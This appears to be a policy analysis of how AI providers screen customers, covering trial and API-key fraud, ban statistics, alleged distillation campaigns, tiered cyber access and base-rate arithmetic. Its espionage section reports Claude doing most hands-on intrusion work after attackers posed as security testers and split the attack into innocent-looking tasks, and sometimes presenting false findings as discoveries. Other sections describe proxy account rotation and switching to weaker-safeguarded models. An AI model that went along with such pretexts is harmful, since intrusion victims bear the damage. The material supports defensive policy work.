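The examples of unusual use need the least adaptation for AI providers. One is a new credit account used mostly for goods that are easy to turn into cash, such as jewellery. Model access is now similarly easy to turn into cash, since a thief can resell it within hours. Another example is a request to add authorised users soon after a change of address. The nearest equivalent for an AI provider would be a customer who changes the contact email and immediately creates several new access keys.

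New activity on a long-unused credential can also be a warning sign. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says that a key created in 2018 for Google's mapping service ran up about $19,000 of charges on Gemini, Google's AI model. Google has not confirmed the customer's claim, but a provider could automatically look for old keys that begin making expensive requests to a different service.

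Documents are becoming weaker evidence of identity. Bakouch reports that fraudsters use generative AI to produce fake identities and documents convincing enough to pass many platforms' checks. A provider that began collecting passports would gain a new source of red flags but would also have to keep up with improving forgeries.

The rule's definition of identity theft would cover Ho's use of Merrill's name, but not someone who opens 500 trials under invented names or signs up in his own company's name without intending to pay.

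### How confirmed cases improve detection

A provider often finds out within weeks whether it judged a new customer correctly. Copilot Pro trials typically last 30 days, according to Sawers (2026), in *GitHub pauses Copilot Pro trials and tightens limits*. When such a trial ends, the provider tries to charge the card and learns whether the payment succeeds. If a customer pays monthly in arrears, the provider learns this when the first bill falls due. Disputes can take longer because the cardholder has to notice the charge first.

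The provider can use these outcomes to correct its methods. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang) describes a model trained on the histories of cards and devices across Stripe's customers. The model can use information about whether a card's earlier trials became paid subscriptions and whether charges to it succeeded. A small company can therefore benefit from data on recent fraud against other companies.

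Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary AI company, offers a 30-day trial and 10,000 people start one in January. Its software marks 1,000 of them as suspicious, but Fernhill lets everyone in with a low usage limit to see what happens. By mid-March it has confirmed 880 abusive trials, 700 of which the software had marked. The other 300 marked customers were honest, and 240 of them were students whose universities route everyone through the same few network addresses. If the software had ignored shared university addresses, it would have marked 750 people, 690 of them abusers. The share of correct warnings would have risen from 70% to 92%, but the software would have missed ten more abusers.

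Fernhill could make that correction without a regulator's help, and could do so again in April after the abusers changed their behaviour. A rule that prescribed the shared-address test in January would have kept flagging the students until somebody amended it.

Once a firm blocks suspicious customers, it no longer learns which of them would have paid. Lin and Wang report that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four AI companies in two months and prevented about $4.4 million in losses, or $8 per trial. The loss figure is an estimate because nobody can observe what a blocked customer would have done. A firm can reduce this problem by admitting a small random sample of suspicious customers under tight spending limits. Payment outcomes can also be misleading, since an honest customer's card may expire and a dishonest customer may dispute a legitimate charge.

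A provider can also have the evidence and fail to act on it. Parks's providers asked him about questionable usage and growing unpaid balances, and he put them off with excuses. Ho posed as Merrill on at least 40 occasions between November 2017 and January 2018 and used delaying tactics to avoid paying. AWS suspended his account only after repeated emails to "Merrill" about payment had failed. In both cases the unpaid balance gave the provider a reason to stop the service, and a strict limit on unpaid use would probably have saved more money than better fraud detection.

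### What account-ban figures show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported banning 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026, the number rose almost eightfold to 11.4 million (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in *Public Data. Public Sources* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site about account restrictions. The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

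About 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026 were reversed, but this does not show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% were appealed. Someone who ran a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest person with a free account may switch to a competitor instead.

The figures also do not measure account fraud. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. The published total combines all of these, so a user who repeatedly asks for prohibited material under his own name counts the same as a thief using a stolen card. In August 2025, Anthropic's description of its enforcement mentioned only the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also named the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, which makes comparisons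 across that change less reliable.

The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people opened them. If one person opened 50,000 accounts with automated tools, banning those accounts would add 50,000 to the total. A company that stopped the same person at sign-up might have nothing to ban. *Oszuści wzięli na celownik AI*, a May 2026 report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, said that Stripe had blocked 3.3 million risky sign-ups in one month at eight AI companies. Those companies could report few bans and still face a great deal of fraud. A ban total also leaves out the accounts a company failed to detect and the money it lost before it acted.

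Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts used by criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, for romance scams, fake investments and bogus police investigations. It learned of the operation from WhatsApp, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, which gives no total for the accounts banned. The criminals used ChatGPT to defraud other people, not OpenAI, and may have been paying for their subscriptions. The case shows that notice from another company is useful, because that company may see the victims when the AI provider sees only messages being drafted.

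### Who pays for the fraud

A company that offers free trials pays for the computing used by people who never intend to subscribe. An extra user of ordinary software costs its maker very little, but every request to an AI model uses expensive chips. Stripe told Every about a large AI company that spent $25 on each free trial and converted only 4% of them into paid subscriptions, so it spent $625 to gain each paying customer. Stripe blamed abuse for most of the unconverted trials.

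When someone pays with a stolen card, the provider may lose the money once the cardholder disputes the charge, and it can't recover the computing the thief has already used. Providers therefore have a financial reason to look for this kind of fraud, whether or not the law requires it. According to Bakouch, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, used Stripe's tool to block 2,000 people a day from abusing its free service.

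Many apps buy model access from a developer and offer their own free trials. If a fraudster abuses one of these trials, the app's maker bears the loss, because it still owes the developer for every request. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, says that fraud cost her product-management app tens of thousands of dollars in a year and that she ended free trials. The developer earns revenue from such abuse and has less reason to investigate it, although it may be better placed to notice the same pattern across several apps.

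Stolen API keys can leave the customer with the bill. A company of three developers in Mexico, which normally spent $180 a month, said someone used its stolen key to run up $82,314 of charges on Gemini in 48 hours in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that Google's support staff cited "shared responsibility", meaning that Google secures the cloud and customers secure their own keys. The developer replied that Google lacked basic protection against catastrophic jumps in usage. Both arguments have merit, because the company controlled the key, while Google could see spending rise to more than 450 times a normal month's total and could have paused the service.

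*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) summarises a November report by Google on the theft of model access, which describes losses of $100,000 in a day and of nearly $1 million before anyone noticed. Customers may learn about the theft too late to limit their losses. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the account owner for a small tyre shop in Brazil wrote that the billing data for a $14,000 loss took ten hours to appear.

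If Google can make the customer pay, it has less immediate financial reason to prevent such thefts than it does with a stolen card. It still has some reason to act, since a bankrupt customer will not pay and bad publicity may drive others away. After researchers found 2,863 exposed Google keys that would also work with Gemini, Google said it had begun detecting and blocking leaked keys, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. A legal duty would add most where the customer bears the loss, because the Red Flags Rule requires firms to consider risks to their customers as well as to themselves.

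Even a provider that bears the whole loss from abusive sign-ups will limit what it spends to prevent them. If one in six sign-ups were abusive and each abusive one cost the company $8, a perfect check would be worth at most about $1.33 per sign-up. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of companies, but it may explain why a firm would choose an automated device check over a careful examination of identity documents. It also leaves out harm to other people, such as the women and men in Storm-2139's images, whose injury is not part of Microsoft's computing bill.

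A provider has little financial incentive to catch a fraudulent account that pays its bills. If someone opened an account under a false name, paid with a valid card and used the model at an ordinary rate, no charge would fail and no cardholder would complain. A provider that charged by usage would make money on each request. It might still notice a shared device or a strange pattern of requests, but it could not check its suspicion against a failed charge or a complaint. Providers do act against some paying customers. Anthropic's ban on accounts from unsupported locations, for instance, makes no exception for those who pay. To enforce a rule like that, however, a provider has to find the accounts without the help it gets from banks and cardholders in finding stolen cards.

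## Misuse by well-resourced actors

Well-resourced actors are state bodies, companies or organised groups that can spend money, staff and time on obtaining access to a service. They often use false accounts, but not always. A state hacking group might steal someone's credentials, or it might sign up through a real company and pay every bill. A lone criminal with less money could also do either. A programme that finds false accounts will therefore catch some well-resourced actors and miss others.

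### Accounts and resources

Documented cases of misuse are much easier to find for accounts opened under false identities than for those opened under real ones. Ho Jun Jia was an individual who used stolen data to rent cloud computing in a games executive's name. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, all large businesses with research staff, of using thousands of false accounts.

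There is less evidence about accounts opened under users' real names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a cybercriminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI, but it is unclear whose name was on the account. Among richer users, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted his company xAI trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it is unclear how xAI obtained them.

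| | Few resources | Many resources |
|---|---|---|
| **False or stolen account** | Ho, who posed as Marc Merrill to rent cloud computing | The campaigns Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| **True account** | No confirmed case; the ransomware seller may be one | No confirmed case; xAI may be one |

The empty cells don't show that such misuse is rare. Developers publish little about the accounts they ban, and a fraud check has no false identity to detect when a criminal signs up under his own name.

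An actor's resources, meaning what it can spend on getting access, used to be a fair guide to its technical skill, but AI has weakened that connection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each sustained attacks on multiple victims. Anthropic thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the finding as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. A developer that sees an expert-looking attack can no longer infer that a government paid for it.

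### The February 2026 distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a weaker AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using distillation to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The details of the alleged campaigns come from Anthropic's own *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

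Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy software developer could also reach. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three wanted material that would improve their models' reasoning, coding or use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to guide the training of another model.

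Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The three companies therefore went through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

The misuse was hard to detect from single requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might write. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Staff reviewing the accounts one at a time would probably have cleared most of them.

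Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

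This evidence supports some of Anthropic's conclusions better than others. Shared cards and identical timing are good reasons to think that one operator controlled a group of accounts. Linking that operator to a company requires more evidence, and Anthropic did not publish the data that would let outsiders check the link. Proving what the company did with the answers is harder still. Latent.Space, an AI newsletter and podcast, has pointed out that a customer's requests do not easily reveal that the customer intends to train a model.

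Many commentators were unsympathetic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that critics pointed to Anthropic's own data collection, including the $1.5 billion it paid to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This criticism bears on whether Anthropic is a fair complainant but has little bearing on whether the accusation is true. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described an American effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Anthropic did have a policy interest in the matter. VentureBeat noted that the company had long campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China and tied the accusation directly to that campaign.

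In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert questioned the importance of the campaigns. According to a reader's summary on Interconnects, he considered the benefit to Chinese companies real but mixed, and DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. By Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

The US government took Anthropic's side in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies may have relied partly on data from the models' developers. The paper also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had used by mid-2025 to train its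 R1 and V3 models, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is common practice, including in the United States (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

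The practice appears to have continued after the February bans. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek's use is no longer negligible. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges in three months. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

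### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. As with the distillation campaigns, the facts come from the company. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write software and run commands, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

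Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, decided whether to move from exploring a network to breaking into it, and later decided which data to steal. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

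The group falsely told Claude that its members worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and it divided the attack into tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Security firms do buy model access to test defences. The group could have given the same answer on a sign-up form that asked why it wanted the service.

Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 because the attack lasted long enough to trigger its detection systems. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations. Anthropic attributes the discovery to the group's behaviour and mentions no identity check.

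Almost nothing about the accounts is public. Anthropic reports that it banned them but doesn't say how many there were or what names, payment methods or countries the customers supplied. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the group used stolen accounts, false names or a real company, and cannot place the case in either row of the table. The case provides no evidence that stricter identity checks would have worked.

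The attribution to the Chinese state is also difficult to assess. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company had "high confidence" in it, but Anthropic's full report names no victims and does not explain what connected the group to the state. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it could see only the group's use of Claude.

### How screening changes

A well-resourced actor can give a provider genuine documents and still hide its identity. According to Anthropic, MiniMax created a shell company with no obvious link to itself. The company ran a proxy service that offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had built the service to collect exchanges between users and American models. Checking a company register could confirm that such a business existed without revealing that MiniMax was behind it.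 Chip rental raises the same difficulty, as the dispute over the Singapore company Megaspeed illustrates.

A well-funded organisation can also wait, paying its bills on time for years, whereas Ho's fraud collapsed over unpaid ones. A ban may barely set it back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company does not sell it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

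That platform also shows how much an intermediary can hide. It served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists linked to civilian and military institutions, and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they typed. Anthropic discovered the platform only after an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, better at spreading and at evading immunity. In another case, an account used to help draft an application for research on viruses related to smallpox turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

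A company can benefit from a model without being a customer of its developer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded what their users typed. Only the vendors could have checked SenseTime's identity, and they may have had no agreement with Anthropic.

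The harm often falls on people who have no connection with the provider. Unlike the victim of a stolen card, the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked had no bill to alert them, and they could not have known from the attack alone which model the group had used. Distillation harms the developer, because a rival copies its product. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to look for distillation even without a legal duty, so such a duty would probably do more to counter espionage than distillation.

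Developers have few confirmed cases to learn from. Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, a tiny fraction of all its bans in that period. The 832 include criminals of every level, so fewer must have belonged to states or large organisations. The imaginary Fernhill could compare its software's predictions with 880 confirmed trial abusers. A team looking for state hackers might confirm a few cases a year and would never learn about the ones it missed, so it would have almost no evidence to support a claim that it catches 90% of state hackers.

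Correctly identifying a user may not establish whether they are misusing the service. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversary states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic bans such users anyway if they are in unsupported regions, but a rule aimed at dangerous conduct would require evidence about the work as well as the institution.

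### The arithmetic of rare customers

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when very few customers belong to the group it is looking for. The share of customers in that group is the base rate. The proportion of alarms that are correct is:

*true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)*

True alarms equal the number of target customers multiplied by the share the check catches. False alarms equal the number of other customers multiplied by the share it wrongly flags.

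In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and a check that catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 3% of the accounts are fraudulent, the check catches 27,000 of the 30,000 and flags 9,700 honest customers. About three in four flags are correct, so staff can reasonably suspend a flagged account before hearing its owner's explanation.

If the provider is instead looking for ten accounts, each belonging to a different well-resourced actor, the same check finds nine of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 other customers. About one alarm in 1,100 is correct. At 20 minutes per alarm, staff would need over 3,300 hours to review them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about one customer in 111,000.

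| Invented example | Accounts checked | Targets | Targets caught | Others flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account fraud | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Ten well-resourced actors | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The same ten among applicants for restricted access | 2,000 | 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| The same applicants, when the ten usually pass | 2,000 | 10 | 1 | about 20 | 5% |

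The provider can raise the share of alarms that are correct by checking a smaller group. If it reserves its riskiest functions for customers who apply for them, and the same ten malicious customers are among 2,000 applicants, the check produces about 29 alarms, of which nine are correct. Staff could spend a whole day on each alarm. This is the statistical case for tiered access, in which ordinary functions stay open to most customers. The argument holds only if the ten need the restricted functions, since a group that can manage with the ordinary model has no reason to apply.

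The calculation so far assumes that the check catches these actors as often as it catches ordinary fraudsters, which is unlikely if the actors have real companies and genuine documents. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of passing the identity check, the check will on average catch one and admit nine, while still flagging about 20 honest applicants. Checking only a small group avoids thousands of false alarms, but it does not make a convincing company easier to detect. Adding more checks of the same kind would not help much, because a shell company that passes a check against the company register will usually also be absent from the sanctions list.

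A larger share of a check's alarms are correct when each malicious actor opens many accounts. If the ten ran 2,000 accounts each, they would hold 20,000 of the million, and the original check would catch 18,000 and wrongly flag 9,800. Almost two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. The distillation campaigns similarly used thousands of accounts because they needed millions of answers, and Anthropic found shared payment cards and synchronised traffic among them. An espionage group that needs only a few accounts gives a provider much less to compare.

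### What refusal gains

When a provider refuses a customer, the customer loses access to one company's product. The effect of the refusal depends on what the customer can use instead.

The easiest alternative is another provider or an older model from the same provider. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The virologists' platform likewise began using a more permissive competitor for questions that Claude would refuse.

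Even so, pushing users towards a weaker model can reduce the help they get. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, and all the exchanges were on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but the benefit it describes is realistic, in that the research continued with a less capable assistant.

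A refused customer can also turn to an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. Someone who runs it on their own machines needs no account, and no provider can read their requests or cut off access. According to AP, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, where some see Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to frontier American ones. An American developer's refusal does little to prevent misuse that an open-weight model can already support.

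For more demanding tasks, refusing a customer delays its access to a capability until an open-weight model catches up. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by six months. A developer that refused a hacking group on the day it launched a new model would deny the group that level of ability for about six months. If it began screening five months after launch, the delay would be about one month. Strict checks are therefore most useful on the newest models, and a provider could relax them as equivalents became freely available. The relevant lag is in the dangerous skill, however, and a model that nearly matches the frontier in writing essays may be much further behind in breaking into networks.

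Distillation may itself shorten that delay, because open-weight models trained on Claude's answers improve faster than they otherwise would. Blocking distillation could therefore prolong the effect of every other refusal. The size of the effect is disputed. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has argued that laboratories with little computing power are unlikely to discover improvements faster than richer ones. If so, they depend more on copying, which would be consistent with Anthropic's finding.

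Others expect the effect to fade. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so developers have less need for Claude or GPT. The newsletter Interconnected argues that ending distillation would set some Chinese companies back temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories most because large technology groups have plenty of their own data. On this view, better customer screening might delay a small company but hardly affect Alibaba, which ran the largest campaign.

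Actors with their own chips have the most freedom, because they can run open-weight models at scale or train new ones. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so restricting access to chips would limit both distillation and independent training. A reader's summary on Interconnects credits Lambert with a similar conclusion, that restricting chips would matter more than policing model outputs. A company that cannot buy enough chips may still rent them through the cloud, so a developer's refusal to serve it achieves less unless cloud providers also screen their customers.

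Developers have limited legal recourse after a distillation campaign succeeds. VentureBeat cites lawyers who doubt that developers own copyright in their models' outputs. A breach-of-contract claim is simpler, but a developer would have to enforce it against a foreign company that had acted through proxies. Shepard reported that US lawmakers have been considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models.

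Refusing service can also deprive the provider of information. Because Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, it could watch the company collect data and react to a new release. Anthropic has also learned about state-supported biological research from details that scientists typed into Claude. Once those users move to an open-weight model on their own machines, no American company sees their requests. A provider might therefore prefer to observe a suspect before closing the account. That choice is easier to defend when the suspect is copying a model than when it is breaking into a hospital or a government ministry, because delay in the latter case puts people at risk without their agreement.

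## How AI developers vet customers for restricted models

AI developers that use tiered access sell everyone a version of a model that refuses the riskiest requests, and they reserve a less restricted version for customers who pass further checks. The clearest examples are in cybersecurity, where a request to break into a system may come from the company that owns it or from a criminal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve some access for vetted security customers, and OpenAI has published enough of its rules for readers to follow an application from start to finish.

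### What OpenAI asks of ordinary customers

OpenAI does not routinely ask people for identity documents before they use ChatGPT. It occasionally asks a user for a government ID to confirm eligibility, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as soon as they came out in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. Because OpenAI knows little about who its ordinary customers are, it relies on refusals and monitoring with them.

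A business may have to identify itself before it can use certain models, features or programmes. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that let organisations use a government ID from a supported country to get access to more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI's current process, described in *API Organization Verification*, has a business check and an identity check, and a customer may have to complete either or both. For the business check, a company gives its legal name and address and accurately describes its activities or intended use. It may also have to supply a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare the answers with government records and screen the company for risk. For the identity check, the applicant photographs an original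 government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, student cards and digital driving licences.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block someone who tries to verify several. This hinders anyone who needs thousands of verified accounts, because each one requires a different person with a real document, but it hardly affects a group that needs only one account. OpenAI's list of requirements also leaves out the owners of the customer company. The risk screening may cover them, but a front company with a genuine registration and a willing director could supply everything on the list.

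The check also does not identify individual users, as the analyst Litan told IT Brew (2025). Once a company with 500 employees has verified itself, OpenAI cannot tell from the check which of them is using the model.

Honest applicants can fail and have little recourse, because OpenAI does not explain individual decisions and its staff cannot override them. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer reports that the name on a Taiwanese identity card, written in Chinese, did not match the English name on the account. The developer then could not try again with a passport. This is a single report, but the same thing could happen to anyone whose identity documents and account name use different scripts. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, so a mistaken rejection only keeps them from using the restricted functions.

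### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models. That month OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its wider set of security products.

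The tiers correspond roughly to two ways a request can fail. Separate screening software may block it, or the model may refuse it because OpenAI trained it to. In August, Daybreak Blue removed the software's cyber blocks from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red offered a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test contained only advanced requests, so it understates how much Blue helps someone who reviews code or studies malware. For the most dangerous work, however, almost all the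 additional help came with Red.

OpenAI changes what each tier unlocks as its models improve. By late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but customers generally needed Red for the same treatment on GPT-6 Astra and always needed it on the GPT-6.2 models, according to OpenAI. The newer models are better at attacking software. In a company test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits for customers without approval. It concedes that these limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, Infobae reports.

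A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI released it to a select group of Red customers on November 5 and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

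### From application to withdrawal

An organisation that wants Daybreak access first describes its security capabilities, the work it wants help with and the account it will use. One of its administrators must approve and submit the application. The applicant then goes through an ID check and confirms basic company information.

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because the last criterion concerns benefits, OpenAI could approve one applicant and reject another who is equally trustworthy. Its guidance does not specify how much weight each criterion carries. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

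The customer also accepts a contract under which false answers are a material breach. Under OpenAI's terms, it must report significant changes to the information it gave, and report suspected misuse immediately. It must allow only its own staff to use the model, and only for authorised defensive work. If misuse of its credentials leads to a third-party claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. These terms give an established security company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company without assets has little to lose.

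Government bodies have their own version of the programme. Contractors can use it to support an approved government mission but not for their own corporate security or commercial products.

After a company is approved, an administrator must still turn on Daybreak for particular employees or projects. Some tools also require the user to turn it on before making a request. A company with 2,000 employees can therefore give access to a team of six and keep the standard safeguards for everyone else.

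OpenAI continues to monitor customers after approving them. International Business Times Australia reports that for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI monitors cyber tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. OpenAI also blocks some requests that could seriously harm critical infrastructure. A customer with zero data retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using the model. OpenAI can suspend anyone's access at its own discretion, without a refund.

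| Level of access at OpenAI | Who goes through checks | What OpenAI asks for | What it unlocks | Controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nobody routinely | Occasionally a government ID | Generally available models with standard safeguards | Refusals and general monitoring |
| Verified organisation | The business, the applicant or both | Company records, a physical ID and sometimes a selfie | Certain models, features and programmes | One verification per person |
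| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | ID, a paid plan and a hardware key from individuals; details of security work from organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Individuals can lose access if they weaken their account security |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Security capabilities, intended work and evidence of eligibility | Fewer refusals on the Astra models; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Administrators enable particular staff or projects |
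| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves separately | A security setup that OpenAI has verified | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved networks by default and monitoring of cyber tasks |

### What an application reveals

Most customers have no use for a model that writes working attacks. When someone requests this restricted function, the developer can therefore infer, before checking any documents, that the applicant is a security professional or an attacker. That group is small enough for staff to examine closely. The request is not evidence of bad intent, since OpenAI designed the programme for defenders.

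The developer can also compare a customer's later behaviour with its application. Suppose a company called Larkfield tells Fernhill, the imaginary AI company, that its six testers examine the payment systems of three hotel chains. Two months later, someone using Larkfield's account asks for ways into the control software of water-treatment plants. Without the application, this would look like any of the thousands of other security questions Fernhill receives. Because the request doesn't match the work Larkfield described, Fernhill can ask who authorised it and suspend access until Larkfield answers. If Larkfield's original answers were false, Fernhill can end the contract without having to prove that Larkfield attacked anyone.

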